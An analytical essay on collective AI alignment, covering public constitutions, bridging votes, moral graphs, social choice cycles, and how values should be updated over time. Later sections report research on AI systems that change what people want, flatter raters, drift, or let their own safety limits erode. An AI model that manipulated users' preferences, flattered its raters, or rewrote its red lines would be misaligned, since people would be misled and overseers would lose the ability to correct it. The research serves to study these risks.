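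Other participants forecast with an AI. Their general cognitive ability did not predict their accuracy, but those who were better at taking another's perspective made smaller errors. That correlation was modest (−0.32) and only just statistically significant, so it needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to recruit people. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large field experiment on retail demand in which the automated forecast did best when uncertainty was high and the horizon was short.

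Given these results, a crowd of people could still improve on a single model, particularly when the crowd is large and its members have something at stake. The results give much less support to pairing one person with a strong model and letting that person decide.

### If people make the answers worse

On tasks where including people lowers accuracy, advocates need another reason to keep people in the network. They could argue that people know what matters to them, or that people are entitled to decide what happens to them even if they decide badly. Law and accountability offer a version of the second reason. Berger and colleagues note that a court can hold a human expert responsible but not an algorithm, and that the European AI Act requires human oversight in high-stakes uses.

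Competition gives companies a reason to remove people from their networks, because waiting for people is slow and paying them is expensive. In Berger's datasets, the recommended method needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases. If one company runs its network with people and a rival gets better answers without them, customers who care only about the answers will move to the rival. The first company could then keep people just to advertise human involvement, while giving them too little time to disagree. A later section covers the loss of human influence across society.

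Advocates can fairly reply that accuracy has no meaning when the question is what to aim for. The hospital staff who discussed moving their clinics out of town had to know when the last bus left and how many dialysis patients would miss it. An AI might answer both questions better than they could. But no later event will show whether shorter waits for most patients justify a harder journey for those few. The meta-analyses don't address such questions, because every experiment in them required researchers to choose a measure of good performance beforehand.

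This reply supports a smaller role for people than the advocates promise, because it justifies asking them about aims but not having them estimate bus times. A network could consult millions of people on priorities and leave everything else to machines. The reply also weakens the claim to superintelligence, since a network can't outperform its members on questions that have no measure of performance.

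An AI can also be right or wrong about what people want. Suppose a model predicted the hospital staff's vote correctly 95 times in 100. Holding the vote would then add little information, and someone might propose skipping it, much as coherent extrapolated volition would replace a vote with a prediction. The argument from authority gives a reason to keep the vote that the argument from values cannot. A predicted vote gives the staff no chance to refuse or change their minds, and nobody has to answer to them if the prediction is wrong.

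Leaving facts to machines and aims to people also has a drawback. The receptionist knew about the last bus because she dealt with the patients who caught it, and she mentioned it because she cared whether they got home. Nobody had listed bus times among the facts to check. If machines had done all the factual work, the staff might have voted on waiting times and floor space without learning that the decision could hurt dialysis patients.

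## Collecting and combining people's values

For people to decide what a network aims for, someone has to ask them what they value, record and combine their answers, and get the network to act on the result. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that develops ways for the public to influence technology, calls this work value elicitation. The methods it lists range from new voting systems to citizens' assemblies. A judgment can be lost at any stage, as the hospital receptionist's objection about bus times could have been.

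### From a public vote to a trained model

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used Anthropic's method of training a language model on written principles, but took the principles from a public vote by 1,002 American adults.

1. Ask. People voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements in Polis, an online discussion tool. The researchers wrote 21 statements to start with. Anyone who had voted 30 times could add more, and people contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
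2. Clean up. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse. They also removed requests that a constitution could not satisfy, such as reporting illegal activity. This left 275 statements.
3. Find the camps. Software placed people who voted alike close together on a map and divided them into two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other.
4. Score. For each statement, the software multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other.
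5. Select. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The cut-off fell at a score of 0.723.
6. Rewrite. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
7. Train. They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

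To reach 0.723, a statement needs about 85 per cent approval in both groups, or at least 72 per cent in one group if everyone in the other approves.

The public's constitution included a principle that the model should avoid giving information without high confidence that it was valid. When Huang and colleagues presented this principle to the model trained on it, the model agreed that accuracy should be a high priority. The other model replied that it did not have principles in that sense. The first model had evidently learned the statement, but that doesn't mean it made fewer confident mistakes. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that researchers had still not investigated how closely such a model follows a particular principle.

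The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version emphasised impartiality more, as well as making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. The two models scored about the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 per cent) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 per cent), and people who chatted with both found little difference. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

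Its answers to opinion survey questions were also two to three percentage points further from those of Americans in every part of the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. People had asked for an impartial assistant, and voters don't answer surveys impartially, so similarity to public opinion is a poor test of whether a system does what the public wants.

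The constitution did not settle conflicts between its principles either. Huang and colleagues left those to the model and wrote that such trade-offs would need much more human input.

### What bridging protects

Multiplying the groups' approval rates is a bridging rule, which favours proposals that people on different sides accept. X uses a different bridging rule in Community Notes, its system for adding context to posts.

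Suppose 70 per cent of people belong to one group and 30 per cent to another. Everyone in the larger group approves of rule X, and nobody in the smaller group does. Sixty per cent of each group approves of rule Y. X wins a majority count by 70 per cent to 60. Multiplying the groups' approval rates gives X a score of 1 × 0 = 0 and Y a score of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so Y wins. Both scores are far below the threshold that Huang and colleagues used, so neither rule would have entered their constitution.

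The product gives even a very small group a veto if its members all vote the same way. This protects minorities from a hostile majority, but it takes no account of anyone's reasons. If X told an assistant not to help managers avoid hiring women, the 30 per cent could still block it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI alignment with legal reasoning, objects that the collective constitution still involves a kind of majority rule. This is unfair to the scoring formula but true for people whom the software doesn't recognise as a group. Suppose one person in ten has a disability, and all disabled people oppose a rule that everyone else supports. If the software has divided people into two groups by their politics, and disabled people make up a tenth of each, the rule scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which easily passes the threshold.

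The number of groups also affects whether a rule passes. A rule that 86 per cent of each group approves would pass with two groups, where it scores 0.74, but fail with three, where it scores 0.64. A network that regrouped its members every week could therefore gain or lose rules even if nobody changed their mind.

### Asking which value is wiser

Bridging can also reward vagueness, because people who disagree on specifics can still agree on a platitude. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, give an example from the public's constitution: "Choose the response that has the most good qualities." With OpenAI's support, they tried to collect more specific values from 500 Americans.

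Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another came from the parent of a boy who refused to do his homework, and the third was about what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol had used. A GPT-4 chatbot then interviewed the participant about what an AI should consider when answering. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked what good the rule protected, or when they had lived by it themselves.

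The chatbot turned the interview into a "values card", which lists what a person pays attention to when they make a choice based on a particular value. The cards distinguish between values that share a name. For one person, honesty means admitting the limits of their evidence, while for another it means speaking from the heart when that feels risky. Participants could edit their cards, and 97 per cent ended up with one.

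GPT-4 then wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. They called the network a moral graph. They used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, to find the leading values. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value with strong support, so if one person considers A wiser than B and another considers D wiser than A, the first person's vote also helps D.

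The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and 89 per cent thought their value had ended up in a fair position. But the researchers showed them their value beside one that others considered wiser and one that others considered less wise, so everyone saw their own value ranked above another. Participants also rated the process above Polis on every question about legitimacy, though the researchers had designed that process themselves.

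Klingefjord and colleagues hoped that experience would count without anyone choosing experts beforehand. They identified 60 interviews with people who had had or considered an abortion. The value these people expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top under PageRank as more people took part, but fell slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. This result is encouraging but covers only one value on one question.

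The graph contained only one small cycle, in which the arrows led back to where they started, and the researchers ignored it. They take the near absence of cycles as a sign that people's judgments fit together. But 85 values make 3,570 possible pairs, and 100 arrows cover at most 3 per cent of them, so contradictions had little chance to appear. In addition, GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A fairer test would show some participants the same change in reverse.

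Participants were as likely to choose values that came from a different question (38.3 per cent of the time) as values from their own question (38.2 per cent). Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values apply to new situations. The result could also mean that people approve of any thoughtful-sounding card, which would undermine the claim that the cards give precise guidance. Training a model on the graph might have settled this, but the researchers had not yet done so when they published.

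### A mediator that drafts the compromise

In Polis and the moral graph, people judge ideas one at a time or in pairs. The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is designed to write a new statement that a whole group can accept. Tessler and colleagues tested it at Google DeepMind with 5,734 people and reported the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

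Tessler and colleagues had small groups in the United Kingdom discuss subjects such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage with the help of an AI. Each person first wrote an opinion. The AI read them all and drafted statements that expressed what the group had in common. People criticised the draft, and the AI revised it. The researchers had trained the AI on successive rounds of human judgments to write statements that the group would approve of as much as possible.

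Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, rating them clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants often changed their views afterwards and moved closer to agreement. Groups that shared their opinions without a mediator did not become less divided.

A statement that everyone endorses can still leave the decision open. People who want more immigration and people who want less could both endorse "a fair and controlled system". A mediator that aims for approval has no reason to remove this ambiguity, though participants might remove it when they criticise the draft. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in a discussion. Exchanging text through a machine may do little to build those relationships.

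The result is a text for people to read. Before it could be used to control an AI system, someone would still have to turn it into training data or a rule, as Huang and colleagues did with votes.

### Rankings and a company's rulebook

OpenAI has used public input to revise its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Just over 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part (OpenAI, *Collective alignment*, 2025). Each person saw between five and twenty requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not read the Model Spec itself.

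OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings matched people's about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI had previously trained the model on human preferences, so its rankings might have matched people's for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec.

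A researcher read people's responses to turn disagreements into proposed changes. Separately, an AI did this by proposing new wording and checking whether it brought the model's rankings closer to people's. The researcher noticed that people wanted AI to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but no researcher could read the responses of millions of people.

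Staff at OpenAI then reviewed the proposals. They adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, and they were less willing to change the rules that rank highest in the document. They sometimes had good reason to overrule participants, who judged one conversation at a time and so might approve of a persuasive political message without considering what would happen if someone generated a million of them. But OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals or ask them whether the new wording expressed what they had meant.

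Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published more of the reasoning behind these rankings in *CoVal*. Participants had also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write their own. The dataset covers 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

Each criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion rated by 16 people therefore counts twice as much as one with the same average rated by one person. Participants never saw the criteria that others wrote, so each participant-written criterion has only one rating, and the formula gives more weight to the researchers' criteria than to the ones participants wrote.

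Hitzig and colleagues also made a short version with up to four compatible criteria for each request. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no moral or religious commentary and another wanted the relevant Islamic context. The short version includes neither criterion. It is easier to use, but Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views in the sample.

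The criteria were tested on new answers with 982 people. Given two answers, a person preferred the one that scored higher a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75 per cent of pairs, so they are a better guide to what the group wants on average than to what any one member wants.

### What rankings leave out

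Rankings do not show how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose three people compare two answers. Two of them value A at 6 and B at 5, and the third values A at 0 and B at 10. A wins by two votes to one, although B has a total value of 20 and A only 12.

Researchers in social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, call this kind of loss distortion. They measure it by dividing the total value of the best option by that of the winner, in the worst case consistent with the votes. Here the ratio is 20/12, or about 1.7. If A were worth 0.1 to each of the first two people and B nothing, the ratio would be 10/0.2, or 50. It can grow without limit as those two people's preference for A becomes weaker.

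Reinforcement learning from human feedback has this problem because developers often train the reward model on comparisons alone. If A wins two-thirds of them, the reward model gets the same data whether everyone finds the answers nearly equal or a third of people strongly object to A. Inconsistent choices can reduce the damage. If the two people who barely prefer A picked at random, B would win two-thirds of the votes on average. But developers can't assume that people with weak preferences will choose at random.

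*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this research, identifies conditions under which alignment methods provably violate desirable requirements for combining preferences. Ratings like those in CoVal help by recording how strongly people feel, but they also give more influence to a person who rates everything 10 or −10 than to one who uses the middle of the scale.

### Votes that go round in circles

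Conitzer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should use social choice theory to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. They worry that inconsistent feedback from different people will make a system behave inconsistently, which can happen even if each person's own feedback is consistent.

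Suppose a health assistant needs a rule for patients who ask whether to stop taking a medicine. It could advise them, explain both sides, or refer them to a doctor. Three groups of equal size rank the rules differently:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advise | Explain | Refer |
| 2 | Explain | Refer | Advise |
| 3 | Refer | Advise | Explain |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer advising to explaining, groups 1 and 2 prefer explaining to referring, and groups 2 and 3 prefer referring to advising. So each rule loses to another by two groups to one.

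If the assistant starts by advising patients and the network votes every week, a majority will replace "advise" with "refer" in the first week, "refer" with "explain" in the second, and "explain" with "advise" in the third. This cycle can continue for as long as people vote, even though nobody has changed their mind. A patient would get a different kind of answer each week, and an observer might conclude that public values were changing rapidly.

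Stopping after a set number of votes is still unfair, because whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the outcome. If the first vote is between "advise" and "explain", the winner then loses to "refer". If the first vote is between "explain" and "refer", "advise" wins in the end. The network could instead require more than two-thirds of the vote for any change, but that would keep whichever rule came first. Bridging would not help either. If each group approved of its top two choices, every rule would have one group entirely against it and would score zero.

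Cycles can be uncommon. If every possible ranking of three options is equally likely, majority votes in a very large group form a cycle about 9 per cent of the time, and adding options makes cycles more likely. But people's views often line up on a scale, for instance from permissive to strict. If everyone likes a rule less the further it is from their favourite point on the scale, majority votes do not cycle.

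In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty extends well beyond majority voting. His theorem covers any rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

1. It works for every possible combination of rankings and always produces a consistent group ranking, without cycles.
2. If everyone prefers A to B, the group does too.
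3. The group's order of A and B depends only on how people order those two, whatever they think of C.
4. No one person's ranking always decides the result.

Pairwise majority voting fails the first condition. Most of the elicitation methods collect something other than full rankings, so the theorem doesn't apply to them exactly, but each still fails a condition similar to one of the theorem's.

- Polis-style voting gives up the second and third. If everyone approves of both A and B but likes A better, the two tie. The opinion groups also depend on votes about every statement, so votes on C can change how A and B score.
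- The moral graph gives up the third on purpose. PageRank uses arrows between other values to decide the order of A and B.
- The Habermas Machine gives up the first in practice. It depends on finding a statement that people will accept, and on their views moving closer together, and some groups may have no common ground to find.
- OpenAI's process gives up the fourth. The company is free to overrule any preference, however many participants share it.

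Arrow's theorem does not show that all methods are equally bad. A designer might reasonably give up the third condition to learn more from people's answers, but be much more reluctant to give up the fourth. The first condition is especially important for a network that keeps taking in values, because a cycle that would stay hidden in a single vote can become a permanent pattern of behaviour.

### Has anyone kept the process running?

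The Collective Intelligence Project comes closest to collecting values continuously. Every other month, it asks people around the world about AI through its Global Dialogues, online discussions that AI helps to run. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports seven rounds with more than 6,000 people from 70 countries, while its *Democracy and AI*, a review of 2025, reports six rounds with over 10,000 people.

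The organisation uses a second system, Weval, to turn people's views into tests that developers can run on their models. In one exercise, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives discussed what makes an AI politically biased. They produced 400 test questions and 107 criteria for judging the answers, with more than 70 per cent agreement across the political groups.

The Collective Intelligence Project describes this as a "continuous feedback loop" from public input to model behaviour and back. It reports that the tests influenced how companies adjusted their models and planned releases in 2025, but its review names no model that changed because of the tests and gives no before-and-after measurements. The surveys run regularly, but each company decides whether to act on them.

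Each of the other trials produced a one-time result: a constitution and a research model, a moral graph, a set of group statements, or a dataset. OpenAI's survey had the clearest route to a product in public use, because OpenAI trains its models with the Model Spec in mind and promised to include the adopted changes in the next version. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec an evolving document and says the company is investing in collective alignment. But its 2025 exercise was a single survey followed by an internal review, and OpenAI did not measure whether its models behaved differently afterwards.

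None of these projects has shown that a deployed system continuously takes in people's values and changes its behaviour in response. Saffron Huang, who co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project and later led the constitution study, already hoped in 2023 to "directly feed people's values into the technology and iterate on that" (Andresen, 2023, *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*). Researchers could use the Global Dialogues to test whether this happens. They could find a question on which opinion shifted between two rounds, then check whether any company's model shifted with it, how long that took, and who approved the change.

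## Updating values over time without drift or manipulation

A network that took in values continuously would repeat four steps for as long as it ran.

1. Observe. It collects people's judgments through votes, ratings or conversations.
2. Revise. It changes its stored values to reflect those judgments.
3. Act. It gives advice, divides up work or makes decisions according to the revised values.
4. Observe again. It collects new judgments from people who have now heard its advice and lived with its decisions.

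Updating the network's values is difficult because its own actions may have changed what people know, what they are used to and what they want by the time it asks for their judgments again. Its values can then drift, meaning they change gradually without anyone deciding they should. The network may also have an influence incentive, a reason to change what people want so that their wants are easier to satisfy.

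### How fast to update

A simple update rule moves the system's value part of the way towards people's latest judgments:

v(t + 1) = v(t) + a(s(t) − v(t)).

Here v is the strength of a value in the system, s is its strength according to the latest judgments, and t counts the rounds. The speed, a, lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the system adopts every new set of judgments outright, and at 0 it keeps the values it started with.

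Suppose a hospital network uses v to record how strongly it favours short waits over easy journeys. After each vote, v moves a fraction a of the way towards the result, s. An organised group floods the vote and raises s by 1 for three rounds, before s returns to its old level. The campaign shifts v by 0.875 if a = 0.5, but by only 0.271 if a = 0.1. The lower setting also makes the network slower to accept a real change of opinion. It needs 22 rounds to absorb 90 per cent of a lasting change, compared with four at the higher setting. If the network updated once a month, absorbing that much of a change in patients' views would take almost two years.

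Slow updating protects less than these figures suggest, because the slow system also takes longer to recover. Four rounds after the campaign ends, the fast system is off by about 0.05 and the slow one by 0.18. The total shift over all rounds is 3 in both cases, but it peaks higher in the fast system. If the hospital closes a clinic whenever v rises by more than 0.5, the campaign causes a closure under the fast system but not under the slow one. Designers could therefore update slowly for decisions that are hard to reverse and quickly for the rest. Changing the speed does not stop the voting cycles discussed earlier, because in those s itself keeps cycling.

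The formula also shows what happens when people's judgments follow the system. Suppose people's reports are 20 per cent their own independent view, u, and 80 per cent an echo of what the system already does, so that s = 0.2u + 0.8v. Then s − v is only 0.2(u − v), so a system with a = 0.5 behaves as if a were 0.1. If the judgments are pure echo, s equals v and the system never moves, while every survey shows that the public agrees with it. If these echoed judgments also contain random error, v drifts. With a = 0.1 and a typical error of 1 per round, v will be about 1 away from its starting point after 100 rounds, on average, and later votes will not correct the drift.

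People may not notice when a chatbot drifts. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a conceptual paper, suggests that a chatbot's answers can come to depend more on past conversations and less on the current message, while the user finds it increasingly useful, familiar and attuned. Satisfaction scores would then rise as the chatbot drifted.

### The incentive to change what people want

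Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use this example to ask which Alice the assistant should obey. If developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would then be truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

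Assistance games cannot represent this problem, because they assume that preferences never change. Carroll and colleagues' model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- the possible states of the world;
- the person's possible "cognitive states", which cover preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- the actions open to the AI;
- a rule that gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the AI's action;
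- a reward function for each cognitive state, which scores events as a person in that state would.

The AI's actions can therefore change the person as well as the world, and the same person can score the same event differently at different times. Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no plan is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Somebody then has to decide whose judgment counts, because the mathematics doesn't determine the answer.

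In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first one and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one +100. His total score is −100 after one theory, 0 after two and 100 after three, so an AI that maximises this total will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Suppose a network that serves people's present wants gets a satisfaction score of 0.6 a round, or 6.0 over ten rounds. It could instead use one round, for no score, to persuade people to want something it is better at providing, and then score 0.9 in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 8.1. Persuasion gives a higher total whenever more than three rounds remain, so a network that maximizes its total score would choose it even without malice.

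Designers could instead score every round by people's original wants. If what the network provides after persuasion is worth only 0.2 a round by that standard, persuasion scores 1.8 in total, and the network goes back to serving people, which scores 6.0. But suppose that after two rounds a medical trial shows that the treatment people have been asking for is useless. Providing it is now worth only 0.1 a round to them, while following their new wants would be worth 0.6. The network keeps providing it and still scores 6.0 by the original wants, but by people's own judgments at the time, they get only 2 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.1 = 2.0.

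### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could pursue when people's wants change. They find a fault in every one.

| Objective | What the AI aims for | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The best score for each moment, as the person judges it then | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The best score for the whole history, as the person judges it at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so it pays to win the person over by any means |
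| Initial reward | The best score by the person's original judgments | It can lock in old wants and leave the person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The best score by the judgments the person would have had if the AI had done nothing | The AI cannot help people improve their judgments, and some harmful influence still pays |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, as long as the person changes just as they would have without the AI | The AI may have almost nothing left that it can do |
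| Myopic reward | The best score for the next step only | The AI is less capable, and quick tricks still pay |
| Privileged reward | The best score by one standard that designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the standard |
| ParetoUD | An efficient plan that every version of the person considers at least as good as inaction | Inaction may be the only plan that qualifies |

An AI that judges by what people originally wanted can even push them away from those wants. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek dreams of being a poet, although the life would not make him happy. An AI that judged by that dream would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it after he had come to hate it.

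Several rows of the table resemble existing systems. Carroll and colleagues match real-time reward to recommender systems that maximise clicks, and final reward to the usual way of training language models on human feedback. In that training, people compare the model's answers after reading them, so the model can earn a better rating by flattering them or hiding information. Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal to follow the predicted wishes of wiser people, is a privileged reward.

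Kaplan's network, in which people vote on the system's behaviour throughout its operation, would come closest to real-time reward. The voting is supposed to keep the network aligned, but it also gives the network a reason to influence the voters. Asking people more often does not remove that reason. Carroll and colleagues point out that even regular retraining may fail to undo a lock-in, because a person who has already changed may ask to stay that way.

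Changing how far ahead an AI plans removes some harmful influence and can encourage other kinds. An AI that looks only one step ahead has no incentive to persuade people slowly, but it can still benefit from clickbait, which attracts readers immediately and makes them stop trusting the site later. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is the most cautious objective. It permits influence that every version of a person would welcome, which matters because people use tutors and therapists in order to change. Even with one person, it tends to forbid almost everything. A network that applied it to millions would need every version of every participant to agree, and in practice would protect whatever arrangements existed when it started.

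They use deliberately tiny examples and assume that the AI knows exactly how people's wants will change. They prove that each objective can fail, but don't show how often it would. They suggest that the model could be extended to a group's combined preferences, the case that matters for a collective superintelligence.

### When models and users learn from each other

A system can entrench people's beliefs without gaining anything from it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn people's opinions and repeat them back. People treat the model as an independent source, so they count their own opinions twice and become more confident. The model then learns from that confidence. Friston and colleagues wanted every message to carry its origin to prevent this kind of double counting.

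In the mathematical version, one AI and N − 1 people estimate an unknown number. Each person takes a fresh measurement every round, tells the AI what they now believe, and hears its summary of everyone's beliefs. The AI gives people's reports a weight of λ₁, and people give the AI's summary a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as their own evidence. If

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

the echo grows faster than the new evidence, and the group becomes certain of a wrong number. Otherwise everyone approaches the truth. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 on both sides are enough. The danger does not necessarily grow with the size of the network, because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group.

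The model also assumes a true answer, which questions of value may not have. A group that agreed on the wrong priorities could not discover its mistake by measuring more carefully. But one could still say the group had become more certain and more uniform than its members' independent views justified.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 agents running on GPT-4.1-Nano. Each agent held a written opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline would benefit young people. Another copy of the model, presented as an expert, read all the opinions and summarized them for the agents, which then revised their views. On all four topics, initially divided opinions gathered near one end of the scale. But the researchers told the agents how far to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence, so the simulation shows where such a loop can lead but provides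 little evidence of how real people would respond.

To study real behaviour, the researchers used 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models through one website over about a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages, and checked whether the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, it did at all three switches. But over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active individuals, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

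Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and do not know why the drops occurred. Updates may have changed what people used the models for. The concepts in a message show what someone asked about, which may differ from what they believe.

They recommend randomised experiments, and a continuously updated network could run one permanently. It could withhold its advice from a random sample of people, ask them the same questions as everyone else, and compare the answers. The difference would be an estimate of how much of a change in public values came from the network. It would be an underestimate, because people in the sample would surely talk to friends who used the network, but without a comparison nobody could tell whether the network had persuaded people or they had changed their minds on their own.

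### Tracking moral change

An AI that learned its values in an age of slavery might have helped preserve slavery, and today's judgments probably contain mistakes that later generations will condemn. Tianyi Qiu had already worked with a different group on *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether AI can keep up with moral change. The group gathered 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and used it to train two language models for each century from the 13th to the 21st. These 18 models represent the people of their time. A set of questions scores any model on 19 dimensions of morality and worldview.

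ProgressGym sets an AI three tasks:

- Follow: match the values of each century as it arrives.
- Predict: match the values of later centuries while seeing only the judgments made so far.
- Coevolve: learn from the stand-in people while they also learn from the AI. The score depends on how far those people still advance towards the values of later centuries.

One family of methods retrained the AI on each century's preferences. Another projected the recent trend in preferences forward and trained the AI on the forecast. Neither was consistently better. With direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model, retraining on current preferences scored slightly higher on Follow (7.03 against 6.95 for the best forecast) and Predict (31.7 against 31.3), while forecasting scored higher on Coevolve (39.0 against 36.7). With reinforcement learning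 from human feedback, forecasting did better on Follow and Predict, but on Coevolve it left the models unable to follow instructions.

Qiu and colleagues describe these results as exploratory and acknowledge that their historical models reproduce past trends only to a limited extent. The models started from Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text. More than 99 per cent of the documents are in English, and for most of the period only a small minority of people could write.

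A deeper problem with the scoring is that Predict and Coevolve reward closeness to later values, whatever those are, although the researchers say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress. An AI that correctly foresaw a slide into cruelty would score well. A network that acted on such forecasts would also govern living people by wishes they do not yet have and may never have, which is the objection to coherent extrapolated volition.

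### Letting AI help shape the values

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues cite ProgressGym as one way for an AI to track moral change, but they do not think tracking is enough. Their own plan, super co-alignment, has three parts.

The first is outside oversight. People cannot directly judge the work of a system far smarter than they are, so automated tests would check for differences between the AI's values and human values, explain the cause and correct it.

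The second is a set of inner motives, so that the AI would behave well even where no rule applied. Zeng and colleagues point out that human morality probably grew out of the care that mammals give their young, which later extended to mates, relatives and groups. They want to give AI a sense of self, then the ability to infer what others think and feel, and finally empathy. They cite early experiments in which agents designed this way put others' interests before their own.

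Finally, people and AI would develop a common set of values. A first draft contains principles for humans (such as respecting an AI's privacy), for AI (such as altruism and safety) and for both (such as mutual trust). Later generations of people and AI would revise these principles.

An AI that helps write the values may write them to suit itself. Zeng and colleagues expect superintelligent AI to ask for dignity, privacy and a right to exist, and see no reason why it should keep to conventional human values. They also concede that an AI that understands people's minds could use that understanding to deceive and manipulate them.

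Besides the final human decision and the red lines mentioned earlier, they propose adjusting protections to each stage of the AI's development and starting early so that the AI learns empathy while people can still control it. They accept that there is "no guarantee" of harmony.

Starting early is sensible, but the final human decision protects people only if the AI has not already influenced those who make it. Red lines should hold up better because they do not depend on current opinion. Yet Zeng and colleagues also want AI systems that can rebuild their own safety boundaries as human values evolve. Unless someone excludes the red lines from that process, the AI could eventually change them.

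Heylighen would doubt that the AI has any interests to include. In his account, values began with living things, which must maintain themselves or die. Language models produce text for other people's purposes and have nothing of their own to preserve. If he is right, giving an AI a self is an odd precaution, because it might create a motive that present systems lack. But his argument does not remove the incentive to influence people. The network in the ten-round example has no wish to survive or dominate anyone, yet it still scores higher by changing what people want.

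### Agent societies cut off from people

If human input keeps a network aligned, its values should decay when people leave. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that no society of AI agents can keep improving itself, remain completely isolated from people, and keep its safety unchanged all at once.

1. Human standards of safety make some texts acceptable and others not. Safety training gives the agents some information about these standards.
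2. In each round, the agents produce a limited amount of text and retrain on nothing else.
3. Rare kinds of safe behaviour may be missing from that text. If a behaviour appears in one output in 1,000, a batch of 1,000 outputs will lack it about 37 per cent of the time.
4. Nothing in the retraining then maintains the behaviour, so it becomes rarer and is more likely to be missing next time.
5. No new information about human standards comes in, so the agents cannot recover what they have lost.

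This is a good explanation of how safety could decay, but it does not prove that safety must decay. The theorem behind the last step shows only that the agents' information about human standards cannot increase, so it could stay the same. A closed society could avoid losing any of that information by keeping an untouched copy of its original model and regularly checking itself against it.

Wang and colleagues also ran 20 rounds of self-improvement with agents built on Qwen3-8B, a small language model. In one version, an agent that set questions and an agent that answered them retrained each other. The average harmfulness of their answers to prompts designed to defeat their safety training rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and their scores on a test of truthfulness fell. In another version, agents stored summaries of their conversations instead of retraining. Their vulnerability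 to attack grew more slowly, but their truthfulness fell faster. The agents already gave harmful answers to the attack prompts at the start, and the researchers report no comparison group that received human feedback, so the decline could be an effect of repeated self-training that human input would not have prevented.

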